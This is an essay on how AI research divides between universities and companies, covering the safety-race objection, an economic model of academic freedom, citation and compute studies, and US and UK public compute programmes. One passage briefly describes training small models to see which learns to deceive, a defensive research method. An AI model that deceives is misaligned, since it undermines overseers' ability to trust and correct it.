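Critics object that another strong competitor speeds up the race, because when one company releases a better model, its rivals hurry and everyone has less time to make the next model safe. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years there, called the race to build AI as capable as people "a very risky gamble" and said no laboratory had solved alignment, according to Fortune (2025). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made much the same criticism.

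Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that the race was putting humanity at risk. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed about the danger. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the question of why anyone would race towards a technology that its own builders think could destroy humanity then spread to lawmakers, investors and the public. A writer at Fortune (2026) took the warning seriously but wanted more information and evidence from Coxon. Resignations show that some insiders have lost confidence in the strategy, but not how much any one company has accelerated AI.

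Anthropic's history gives the objection some support. Before starting the company, the people who had shown how predictably models improve with scale also led the training of GPT-3. RLHF made language models safer and much easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledged a continuing debate over whether it "really" counted as safety research. The company defended it as a foundation for later safety methods. RLHF can serve both safety and profit, since a technique that makes a model more obedient will often make it more profitable.

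Anthropic saw the danger and generally did not publish research that would make models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The episode shows that a company can study a strong model without immediately selling it, but it also suggests that one company's restraint does little to slow the others.

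The companies' main reply to the objection is that others would build these systems anyway. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. The constitution describes Anthropic's strategy as "a calculated bet", on the reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

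This reply is convincing against the idea that Anthropic could stop AI by closing, but much less so as a defence of entering the race, because a new competitor can make dangerous systems arrive sooner even if they were certain to arrive eventually. If the competitor brings them forward by one year, the field is a year better prepared if the company's research saves two years of safety work, but six months worse off if it saves only six months. Anthropic's 2023 essay did not estimate how much sooner the systems would arrive or how much safety work would be saved. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the essay, Matuschak also found no discussion of the company's own incentives to accelerate, or of why rivals would use its safety research.

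Every company can give the same reply, and each may be right about the others while all of them move faster than they would like. Some insiders therefore want outside limits on the whole industry. In July 2026, employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development, and Tsimerman welcomed it. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

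All three of the narrower claims could be true even if Anthropic is wrong about competing. Researchers who need a strong model or its training records could get them from a company that gives outsiders enough access, or from a government laboratory that trains its own model. Those who need to work alongside the people building the models can join an existing company. Dragan's move gave Google DeepMind a safety director without adding a competitor. The case for competing, however, depends heavily on the third claim, because a company whose safety researchers cannot change its own products is unlikely to improve the products of other companies.

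## The view that universities and companies do different and complementary work

Some researchers worry less about the gap in resources, because they think universities and companies are good at different parts of the same process. Universities look for new ideas, most of which will fail, and companies turn the few that work into products. Google's founders developed PageRank, the web page ranking method that made the company famous, as students on a publicly funded library project at Stanford. RLHF also grew partly out of academic work before OpenAI applied it to GPT-3.

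Economists commonly argue that governments should fund early research because a company cannot keep all the benefits of a basic discovery, and so will spend too little looking for one. This argument justifies a subsidy but does not explain the need for universities, since a government could give the same money to companies. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008), Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein offered an explanation based on who decides what a scientist works on.

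### Freedom, pay and the distance to a product

In their economic model, an idea has to pass through a series of stages, like the steps from a discovery in biology to a drug, and earns nothing unless it passes all of them. At each stage, a scientist can take a practical approach, which may move the idea forward, or an alternative approach, which may be more interesting but will not move it forward. Nobody knows which approach the scientist will prefer until the scientist has studied the idea.

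A university lets scientists choose their approach. A company makes them take the practical one, and has to pay them more because they value the choice. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the practical approach succeeds
- α, the chance that the scientist prefers the practical approach anyway
- R, the university salary, which equals what the scientist could earn outside research
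- z, the extra pay the scientist would need to take the less attractive approach
- W, the value of completing the stage, which is the product's value at the last stage and the expected value of the remaining work at earlier ones

A stage is then worth αpW − R at a university and pW − R − (1 − α)z at a company. The company does better when (1 − α)pW > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pW > z. A stage should therefore move to a company once the expected gain from practical work exceeds the cost of getting an unwilling scientist to do it. α drops out because a manager's orders matter only when the scientist would have chosen other work, and the extra pay compensates for exactly those cases.

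Suppose a project has four stages and ends in a product worth $5 million. Let p and α both equal one half, R equal $60,000 and z equal $240,000, which makes the company salary $180,000. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, because each stage's value depends on the stages after it.

| Stage | Value of completing it | Net value at a university | Net value at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
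| 4 | $5,000,000 | $1,190,000 | $2,320,000 |
| 3 | $2,320,000 | $520,000 | $980,000 |
| 2 | $980,000 | $185,000 | $310,000 |
| 1 | $310,000 | $17,500 | −$25,000 |

The company should take over at stage 2, where pW is $490,000. It would lose money on stage 1, so without a university nobody would start the project. W always rises as the work advances, and Aghion and colleagues proved that it is never best to move a project from a company back to a university, even if some later stages are much harder than earlier ones.

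They also considered what happens if companies buy ideas too soon. In their example of an eight-stage project, universities should do the first three stages, which gives a 7.8% chance of final success. If a company buys the idea after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4%, because the company pays higher salaries and so hires fewer scientists. This example exaggerates the loss, since it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing.

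A second version of the model allows for useful distractions. A scientist who ignores the practical task sometimes has an idea that starts a new line of research but is too far from any product to interest a company. The expected value of such ideas counts as a further cost of moving to a company. In the four-stage example, if the alternative approach had a 1% chance of producing an idea worth $30 million, this would add $300,000 to the $240,000, and stage 2 should stay at the university.

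This version predicts that an idea will lead to more varied research at a university than at a company. Aghion and colleagues had only suggestive evidence for it, from a study of 49 start-ups in which just one changed its core business. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues applied a later version to mouse genetics. It also predicts that company researchers will concentrate on late-stage projects that end in patents. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies that found AI research had narrowed to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part.

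Real companies are less strict than the ones in the model. 3M and Google have let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. But a manager can withdraw that freedom at any time and has more reason to do so as the work gets closer to a product, whereas a university that grants tenure has largely given up that power.

The argument depends heavily on the pay gap. A study of biologists with several job offers found that positions with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. In the basic model, if companies pay 25% more, a university can start work that no company would take on only if academics choose the practical approach unprompted more than 80% of the time. That seems high if the freedom to choose other approaches is supposed to be so valuable. Aghion and colleagues replied that the study left out scientists who would not work for a company at any salary, and that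 companies also have to pay supervisors. They also thought the lost lines of research could matter far more than the salaries.

Company salaries in AI are often several times academic ones, but the difference is hard to interpret as compensation for lost freedom. Companies are competing for scarce experts, and some researchers, such as Dragan, move partly to get the data and compute their own questions require. For them z may be close to zero. A low z and a very valuable final product both favour moving research to companies early, so the basic model gives universities a smaller role in AI than in a field with modest profits and dull company jobs.

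### Novelty and citations

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is the best direct comparison of the two sectors' papers. The researchers collected papers published at major AI conferences from 1995 to 2020 and sorted the teams into academic, industrial and mixed, using the authors' affiliations at the time. Their main statistical analyses covered about 149,000 papers for citations and 205,000 for novelty.

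Company papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than academic ones to be among the most-cited tenth five years later. Larger teams and better-known authors explain some of this gap. After allowing for these factors, subfield and year, Liang and colleagues still found that company papers averaged more citations over three years, by roughly 20% if they used natural logarithms. Company teams also produced 25 of the leading language and vision models of 2022, compared with two from academic teams.

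The researchers measured novelty by looking at which journals and conferences each paper cited together. Citing both a radiology journal and a machine learning conference, for example, is an unusual combination, and a paper's score depends on how rare its most unusual combinations are. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company teams, and academic teams still scored higher after similar adjustments. However, the difference between robotics and language research was more than twice the difference between academic and company teams.

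This is a rough measure of originality. One paper that scored highly applied an existing type of neural network to chest X-rays, which may be useful but is not really a new idea about AI. A paper that cited only work from the usual conferences would score poorly even if it changed the field.

The results for mixed teams fit the economists' emphasis on control. Papers by mixed teams received the most citations but were less novel than those by purely academic teams. The mixed teams' papers were more cited and more conventional when company researchers were both first author, who usually does most of the work, and last author, who usually supervises it. Papers led by academics were more novel and less cited. The leaders' habits seem to have shaped the work, and collaboration did not combine the strengths of the two settings.

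Liang and colleagues concluded that each sector contributes something the other could hardly replace, and they encouraged students to keep pursuing unusual work. Their data are better evidence that the sectors differ than that they help each other. Earlier research on science in general had found that very novel papers receive few citations at first but catch up later, whereas the academic AI papers did not catch up. Company teams also cited other company teams disproportionately often. If companies regularly used academics' unusual ideas, their papers would probably cite more of that work, although companies can also acquire ideas by hiring the students who had them.

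### Methods from small laboratories

The methods used in current language models are better evidence that ideas pass from universities to companies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in V3, and estimates how much compute went into the research that introduced each one.

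Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch at the University of Edinburgh developed byte-pair encoding from an old method of data compression to help translation programs cope with rare words. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that most often occurs side by side, so common words become single units and rare words remain in pieces. Barnett estimated that the experiments took 9 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 chip could do in two and a half hours at its peak rate. Most large language models now break up text with some version of this method.

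Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, introduced FlashAttention in 2022. A transformer compares each token in a text with the others, and storing all the comparisons takes a lot of memory. Chips were losing time moving this data between slow and fast memory. FlashAttention does the calculation in blocks small enough for the fast memory and then combines the results, which gives the same answer sooner. The researchers used hardware equivalent to about eight A100 chips, the generation before the H100. A well-funded laboratory could buy that much, though few students could.

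About half of the techniques could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer. This figure leaves out failed experiments, later tests on bigger models and anything companies have kept secret, so it probably understates the computing power the research required. The amount of hardware used for new techniques slightly more than doubled each year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical technique of 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, which would exclude nearly every university group.

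Others doubt that small laboratories can keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argued that many of the most notable innovations came from the organisations with the most compute. Its examples were modern language models, research on how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models, all of which came from Google or OpenAI.

The history of the transformer partly supports each side. Google researchers invented it, but they trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips. Many universities could have run the same experiments. Training GPT-3, which showed how much a very large transformer could do, took about 7,500 times as many operations. A small group can still discover a good method, but it often needs a company to test whether the method works at full scale.

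AI itself may now be widening the gap. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (September 2026), the academics Chandar and Frazier cite OpenAI's report that its median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Company staff also use models months before the public can. If that advantage lasts, even research on small models will go faster inside a company, and universities will not catch up just by choosing questions that need less hardware.

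### Joint posts, fellowships and grants

Joint appointments are the oldest way for researchers to work in both settings. Yann LeCun kept a professorship at New York University while he founded and led Meta's FAIR laboratory. He left Meta in late 2025. Such professors can learn which problems arise in large systems and bring them back to their students. But their two employers have different rules on secrecy, and students may be unable to discuss the most interesting part of their supervisor's work.

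Company fellowships give younger researchers some of the same benefits for a limited time. Google has supported doctoral students since 2009 and pairs them with company mentors. Anthropic's fellows programme pays outside researchers to work on safety for several months, gives them compute and a mentor, and aims for each project to produce a public paper. Fellows get access that a university could not offer, but they usually work on questions that interest their mentors.

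Grants leave academics more choice over their research. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, with an initial £15 million for research on making AI systems safe and controllable. It offered outside researchers up to £1 million each, along with computing from Amazon's cloud business. Amazon and Anthropic are among the backers, but no company runs the programme.

Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity, put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute in June 2025. The newsletter article *The Antibiotic Warning* describes it as an attempt to keep basic AI research in universities and give academics an alternative to company jobs. That is about what OpenAI spent on training GPT-4, but the money would go much further on research like FlashAttention than on training a frontier model.

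### Dangers that appear late, and people who do not come back

In the economic model, universities have no role once a project has moved to a company. This makes sense if the only remaining question is whether the product will work. But some dangers, like the recklessness behind the 2026 hacking incidents, may appear only once an AI system is very capable or widely used, when universities are least able to study it. The model also includes only the product's value, not harm to other people.

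In drug development, one of the main examples for Aghion and colleagues, companies pay for the late trials of a new drug, but hospital doctors run many of them and a regulator can refuse to approve the drug. AI companies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready.

The version with useful distractions could allow for this problem. Suppose a scientist who ignores the practical task sometimes finds a serious fault that the company has little reason to look for, because other people would bear the harm. Finding such faults would then be another reason to leave some late-stage work to scientists who choose their own questions. This would justify keeping universities involved up to release and afterwards, but only if companies gave them access to the finished system.

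The model also assumes an unlimited supply of scientists, so companies can hire them without taking any from universities. In practice the supply is limited, and the people companies most want are often those who would have trained the next group of students. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* warns that their departure threatens curiosity-driven research and independent criticism. Universities might gain as much as they lost if most of these researchers returned after a few years with new skills. If they stay away, companies will eventually have fewer new ideas and fewer trained researchers to draw on.

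## Whether academics have enough computing power

All three views correctly assume that universities have far less compute than the leading companies. Whether academics have enough depends on the experiment, because some useful AI experiments take a few days on one server and others would take thousands of years.

### One server and a frontier training run

Developers usually estimate the work in a training run with a short formula:

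operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these models the formula counts only the weights in use.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^21 operations in total. A well-equipped university group might have a server with eight H100 chips, which together can do at most about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. If the server averages 40% of that speed, because the chips are often idle while data is moved, training would take 562,500 seconds, or about six and a half days.

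Epoch AI's latest published figure for the largest known training run is about 5 × 10^26 operations, for xAI's Grok 4. That is roughly 280,000 times as much work, and it would take the same server about 5,000 years. Newer models have probably used more. Michael Parekh's newsletter, citing New York Times figures, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations.

A strong model does not always need so much computing power. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A reply pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more.

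| Training run | Operations | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10^21 | 6.5 days |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | up to 10^26 | up to 1,000 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10^27 | nearly 10,000 years |

The long times only illustrate the amount of work, since a model of that size would not fit in the server's memory. The gap also keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold each year since 2020. These figures exclude the experiments companies run before a final training run, which Epoch AI counts separately as research spending.

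Academics can do more with small models than many of them assume. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked academic researchers what hardware they had, then measured how quickly such hardware could train well-known models. One was Pythia-1B, an open model with about as many parameters and training tokens as the one above, which its developers had trained on 64 chips in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four chips could do the same training in 18 days, using about a third as many chip-days, if researchers chose efficient code and memory settings. They extrapolated from short stretches of training, so the estimate does not allow for crashes or for colleagues who need the same machine.

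But researchers seldom need only one run. If a group compared three ways of training the one-billion-parameter model, and trained each version five times to check that any difference was not due to chance, the 15 runs would occupy the eight-chip server for more than three months. If a reviewer then asked for the same comparison on a model ten times larger, with ten times as much data, the group would need 100 times as much compute and would have to find it elsewhere.

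### Who gained and lost after 2012

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) was the first large study of the compute gap. It covered 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on other subjects. After the Toronto group's ImageNet victory surprised most of the field in 2012, AI researchers suddenly needed graphics cards, while researchers in areas such as software engineering carried on much as before. Ahmed and Wahed could therefore use the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each type of organisation would have published at AI conferences if neural networks had not taken off.

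Compared with that estimate, the large technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference. The 50 highest-ranked universities published 40 more, partly by writing papers with those companies. Universities ranked 201–300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301–500 published five fewer.

This is good evidence that the rise of neural networks changed who published at AI conferences, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Neural networks also increased the value of large datasets and of the few people who knew how to train them, and companies could pay for both. To connect the change to compute, Ahmed and Wahed analysed the words in the papers and found that large technology companies wrote more about neural networks than either group of universities, but the companies might have done so because they had more compute, more data or more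 of the people with these skills.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and selected the quarter that had used the most compute relative to others of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams from companies alone produced about 81%. The largest language-style model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learns from protein sequences. Although its makers had access to a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

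They also looked up the hardware described in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with a company author used hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics. But many of the others had about the same equipment as university groups, which matters when comparing this study with surveys.

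Academics seem to have responded partly by changing what they study. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across the 25 largest areas of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in paper abstracts was associated with a fall of about 1.7% in the share of papers by purely academic teams. For research on language models, the fall was about 2.8%. These effects are small, and an abstract that mentions GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips most developers use for AI) is only a rough sign of how much compute the research needed.

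Academics have also turned to models that companies give away. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers that studied BERT or related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. Using these models is a sensible way to do a lot of research with little hardware, although companies' decisions about what to release then affect what academics can study.

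Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the gap in computing power to staffing and research interests as well as money. Large clusters of chips need full-time engineers to keep them running, and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Some academics also find it dull to make small improvements to a widely used method. A university group given a thousand chips might therefore struggle to use them well or might not want to use them.

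### Why most academics reported similar use

The best evidence on the other side is *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a survey of researchers about their own work. Gelles and colleagues listed about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, or who held technical AI jobs at companies. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones in the spring and summer of 2022. Of those who finished the survey, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry.

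Gelles and colleagues asked academic and company researchers about the most compute-intensive project they had worked on in the previous five years. Company researchers reported spending significantly more money on compute, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the GPU-hours they reported (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Gelles and colleagues trusted GPU-hours more than spending because many academics use machines their university has already bought, and so report a cost of zero, and because cloud companies often give universities a discount.

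Compute was not most respondents' main problem. For their most significant project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire someone first and about a fifth would buy compute first. They also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

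These results and the studies of papers and models can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things. Gelles and colleagues ranked all the answers and tested whether one group tended to rank higher. Suppose that 100 academics and 100 company researchers each used 2,000 GPU-hours, except for one company researcher who worked on a model like Grok 4, which would have taken about 350 million GPU-hours at the rate assumed above. The company group's average is then 3.5 million GPU-hours, but the test finds almost no difference because the other 99 company researchers gave the same answer as the academics.

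The questionnaire also obscured the size of the largest projects. Its highest answer was "more than 500,000" hours, so someone who had used 600,000 would have given the same answer as someone who had used 350 million. With only 120 company researchers, the sample may not have included anyone who had trained a frontier model.

Counting GPU-hours also ignores differences in speed between chips. A new data-centre chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledged. If academics and company researchers used similar numbers of hours but the companies' hardware was much faster, the survey would agree reasonably well with the NeurIPS data.

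Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent wrote that "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Researchers who do this will report few problems with compute, perhaps because the work is just as interesting, or because they have stopped thinking about experiments that are out of reach. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that people who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough, and that academics in this group worried more than anyone else.

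The survey is also old. Researchers answered it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and if Epoch AI's growth rate has held, frontier training runs have since become about a thousand times larger. A typical academic in 2022 probably had enough compute for a typical project, but academics who wanted to study the largest models already did not. The second group was small, but it wanted to study many of the questions about risk that led Dragan and others to join companies.

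### AI models as research tools

None of these studies measured how researchers use AI models to do the research itself. Agents can now write an experiment's code, run it, look for errors and summarise the results. If OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human labour is accurate, a team of ten people there does as much work in a day as 41 people without agents.

Anthropic published a different kind of estimate in September 2026, calculating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates deserve some caution because both companies sell the tools they are describing, and Anthropic relied on ratings by its own models. A day's work by an agent may also be worth less than a day's work by a good researcher if someone has to check it. But even if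 the true figures are half as large, researchers without these tools are at a serious disadvantage.

University groups can buy access to the released models, so they differ from companies mainly in what they pay and when they get access. Figures on what universities spend are scarce, but the bill could become a problem. If each member of a ten-person group used $50 worth of AI on each of 250 working days, the group would pay $125,000 a year, roughly the salaries of two postdoctoral researchers in the United States. Someone who won a grant three years ago probably didn't budget for that. A company that runs its own model pays for chips and electricity but not the retail price.

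Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history, and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly. Cheaper AI helps academics who are content with last year's abilities, but it helps much less if company researchers respond to lower prices by using far more AI and moving to each new model as soon as it exists.

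Academics could run an open-weight model on their own server instead of paying a company for each request. They could then be sure that nobody would change the model halfway through a study. But the chips that run the model cannot train anything at the same time, and academics would still lack the unreleased models that company staff use, which ordinary university funding cannot buy.

### Public compute in the United States

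Governments have tried to narrow the gap by funding programmes that give particular groups access to computing power. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) calls this public compute. The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) started as a pilot in January 2024. It pools machines, data and AI models from federal agencies, universities and companies, and lends them to researchers and teachers.

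Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that the machines behind the early pilot were together equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. AI projects could use them only part-time, for about 3.3 million GPU or node hours (a node is one machine in a cluster). At full speed, those hours would provide about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about ten days' work for all the machines together. At the 40% rate, this allocation for the whole country would train the one-billion-parameter model about 700 times, but it would provide well under 1% of the operations that went into Grok 4.

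The number of users has also been modest. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners. Gelles and colleagues found email addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published at leading AI venues. These figures can't be compared directly, because some of those people worked for companies, a team may include many people, and many NAIRR users work in other sciences. But they suggest that most American AI researchers have never used the programme.

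Waiting times are harder to determine. In 2024 the pilot's reviewers considered requests every month, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If a good proposal needed more than the chosen machine could offer, they moved it to another that could meet the need "to the extent possible". A researcher could therefore win approval and still receive less computing power than the experiment required. NSF's count of supported projects includes these cases, and its announcement does not give how many people applied or what share of the requested hours they received.

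The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) compares the computing time that researchers request with the time they get. From 2016 to 2024, it met between 40% and 58% of the demand for ordinary processors each year. In 2025 it tripled its capacity, and the share rose to 84%. Most AI training needs GPUs, so these figures are weak evidence about AI researchers' access, but they show that a government can meet more of the demand by buying more machines.

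NSF's newest investments pay mainly for people to organise and support the American system. In September 2026 it gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, the operations center will coordinate the providers, build a single national website for applications, train users and help turn the pilot into a permanent service. It does not add many chips, but it should help the many researchers who have never used a supercomputer, and it addresses the shortage of engineers that Besiroglu and colleagues described.

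The same is true of the $100 million programme of regional hubs that NSF announced in August 2026. There will be up to ten hubs, at most one per state or region, so each would receive about $10 million on average. NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and teaching, while universities, states, charities and companies contribute the computing power. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that intend to help. If the partners are generous, the hubs could provide much more compute than $100 million would buy. But regions with rich universities and large companies will probably find generous partners more easily, and those are not the places that lost ground in Ahmed and Wahed's study. The arrangement also leaves academics partly dependent on the industry, which worried the AI Now Institute about NAIRR from the start.

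The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026), which NSF requested, warned that the number of researchers who need advanced computing and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It recommended that NSF work with other agencies and vendors, and concentrate on what researchers most need and cannot get from their own institutions.

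### The British AI Research Resource

Britain put more of its money into a few large machines. The first phase of its AI Research Resource consisted of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,444 H100 GPUs, according to the government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), so it can supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year. The government's description of the *AI Research Resource* now lists a machine called Zenith instead of Dawn.

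The consultancy London Economics evaluated the first phase for the government in a report published in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises its very favourable findings. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of government projects. Researchers at 43 British universities had run 414 projects. The great majority of the users surveyed thought that the benefits outweighed the trouble of getting access, and about two-fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services.

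Surveys of users leave out anyone who applied unsuccessfully or never applied. But the evaluation also found that there was enough capacity to meet demand in the period it covered, which would be hard to explain if many academics had been waiting. Demand may have been slow to develop, though, because the programme was new and few people knew how to use it.

That period of ample capacity seems to be over. The evaluators saw early signs that the system's capacity was limiting demand as the government gave more of it to other users, especially start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups had submitted more than 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours, 40% more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year even if it served no one else. Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund,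 took this as a sign of success and doubled the compute available to the start-ups it supports. Unless total capacity grows just as quickly, academics will get a smaller share.

An academic's chances also depend on the size of the project. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes a Gateway route that is open all year and gives prompt decisions. It offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours for up to three months, enough to train the one-billion-parameter model eight times. Larger projects had to use AI Open Access, which offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or 12 months and had fixed deadlines. The latest call closed on 17 July 2026, according to an archived change to the government's *AI Research Resource* (2026) page. A group that needed 100,000 GPU-hours in August would have had to wait for another call, even if the queue on the machine itself was short.

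The largest award, 1.4 million chip-hours, would be a great deal of compute by academic standards. A server with eight chips would take 20 years to supply that many hours. At 40% of peak speed, they provide about 2 × 10^24 operations, which is more than six times as many as GPT-3 needed but only 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Thirty-four such awards would take up all of Isambard-AI for a year. If one project had the whole machine to itself, it would need about 18 months to complete a run of 10^26 operations and more than seven years to match Grok 4.

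In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, including a new supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. The expansion will allow many more academic projects, but it won't bring universities closer to the frontier. Frontier training runs would grow 32-fold in five years even if they only doubled each year, and they have been growing much faster than that. Salmon noted that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a single year on an international list of the most powerful supercomputers.

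The amount of public compute Britain would need is hard to estimate. Another firm of consultants, Technopolis, estimated for the government that British users already need 33–40 billion H100-hours a year, and that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's demand. These estimates are inconsistent, because 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, roughly 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply. The survey's finding that national facilities provide just under a third of academics' usage is more believable, although Technopolis warned that existing users of those facilities were probably over-represented.

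Total capacity can also mislead because researchers do not regard all chips as interchangeable. Eight universities in the north of England have shared a system called Bede, and six of them agreed to keep it running when its funding ended in July 2026. According to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026), too many people want the newest chips and too few want the older V100s. The university encouraged its researchers to try the V100s, which are still good for some scientific calculations. A count of national capacity would show spare GPUs while AI researchers were queueing for the ones they needed.

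### Which studies public machines allow

Public compute is very useful for experiments on many small or medium-sized models. A group with 10,000 GPU-hours could train several copies of a small model on slightly different data and see which version learns to deceive. Anthropic planned similar experiments with small models. Academics can also repeat such experiments often enough to tell a real effect from chance, which few could afford if they had to rent chips.

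Academics can use the same machines to study large open-weight models that they could never have trained. Llama 3.1-405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, but a university server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. To fit the model on one such server, researchers have to compress it, which may change the behaviour they want to study. With two or more servers on a public system, they can run it uncompressed, record its internal activations, and train it further.

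Some projects need much more than that, though still far less than a frontier run. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a team that has used 180,000 GPU-hours to build models of people's daily lives from video, partly to help people with dementia who forget the next step in a task. The work would have taken two and a half years on one eight-chip server. A group at University College London is using Isambard-AI to build language models for British languages, because most commercial models centre on American English. Companies have little financial reason to do this kind of work, so it is a good use of public money even if the models are far from the strongest.

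But academics cannot use public machines to find out what happens when someone trains a model with 10^26 operations. If a dangerous behaviour appears only at that scale, researchers on Isambard-AI can study it only after a company releases the model's weights, and they cannot test different ways of training the model from the start. More chips would not give them a company's training records or deployment data either.

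Short awards are a problem for slower research. A doctoral student may need three or four years to develop a method, test it on successively larger models and answer objections, but the British awards last from three months to a year. The student can apply again, but may have to stop for months if the application fails or the call is late. Company researchers can also lose their chips when a product team needs them, but they don't usually have to wait for a national competition to get them back.

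Governments also have to decide which research should get scarce computing time. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public compute to favour work that companies are likely to neglect, such as studying how large models work, making them safer, and building models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. The American programme includes interpretability, security and trust among its aims. Britain's AI Open Access route favoured scientific discovery using AI and fields such as materials science, nuclear fusion and medical research. These are worthwhile subjects, but a system that gives most of its largest awards to scientists who use AI may do little for researchers who study whether AI is safe.

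## What happens to public research when academics join companies

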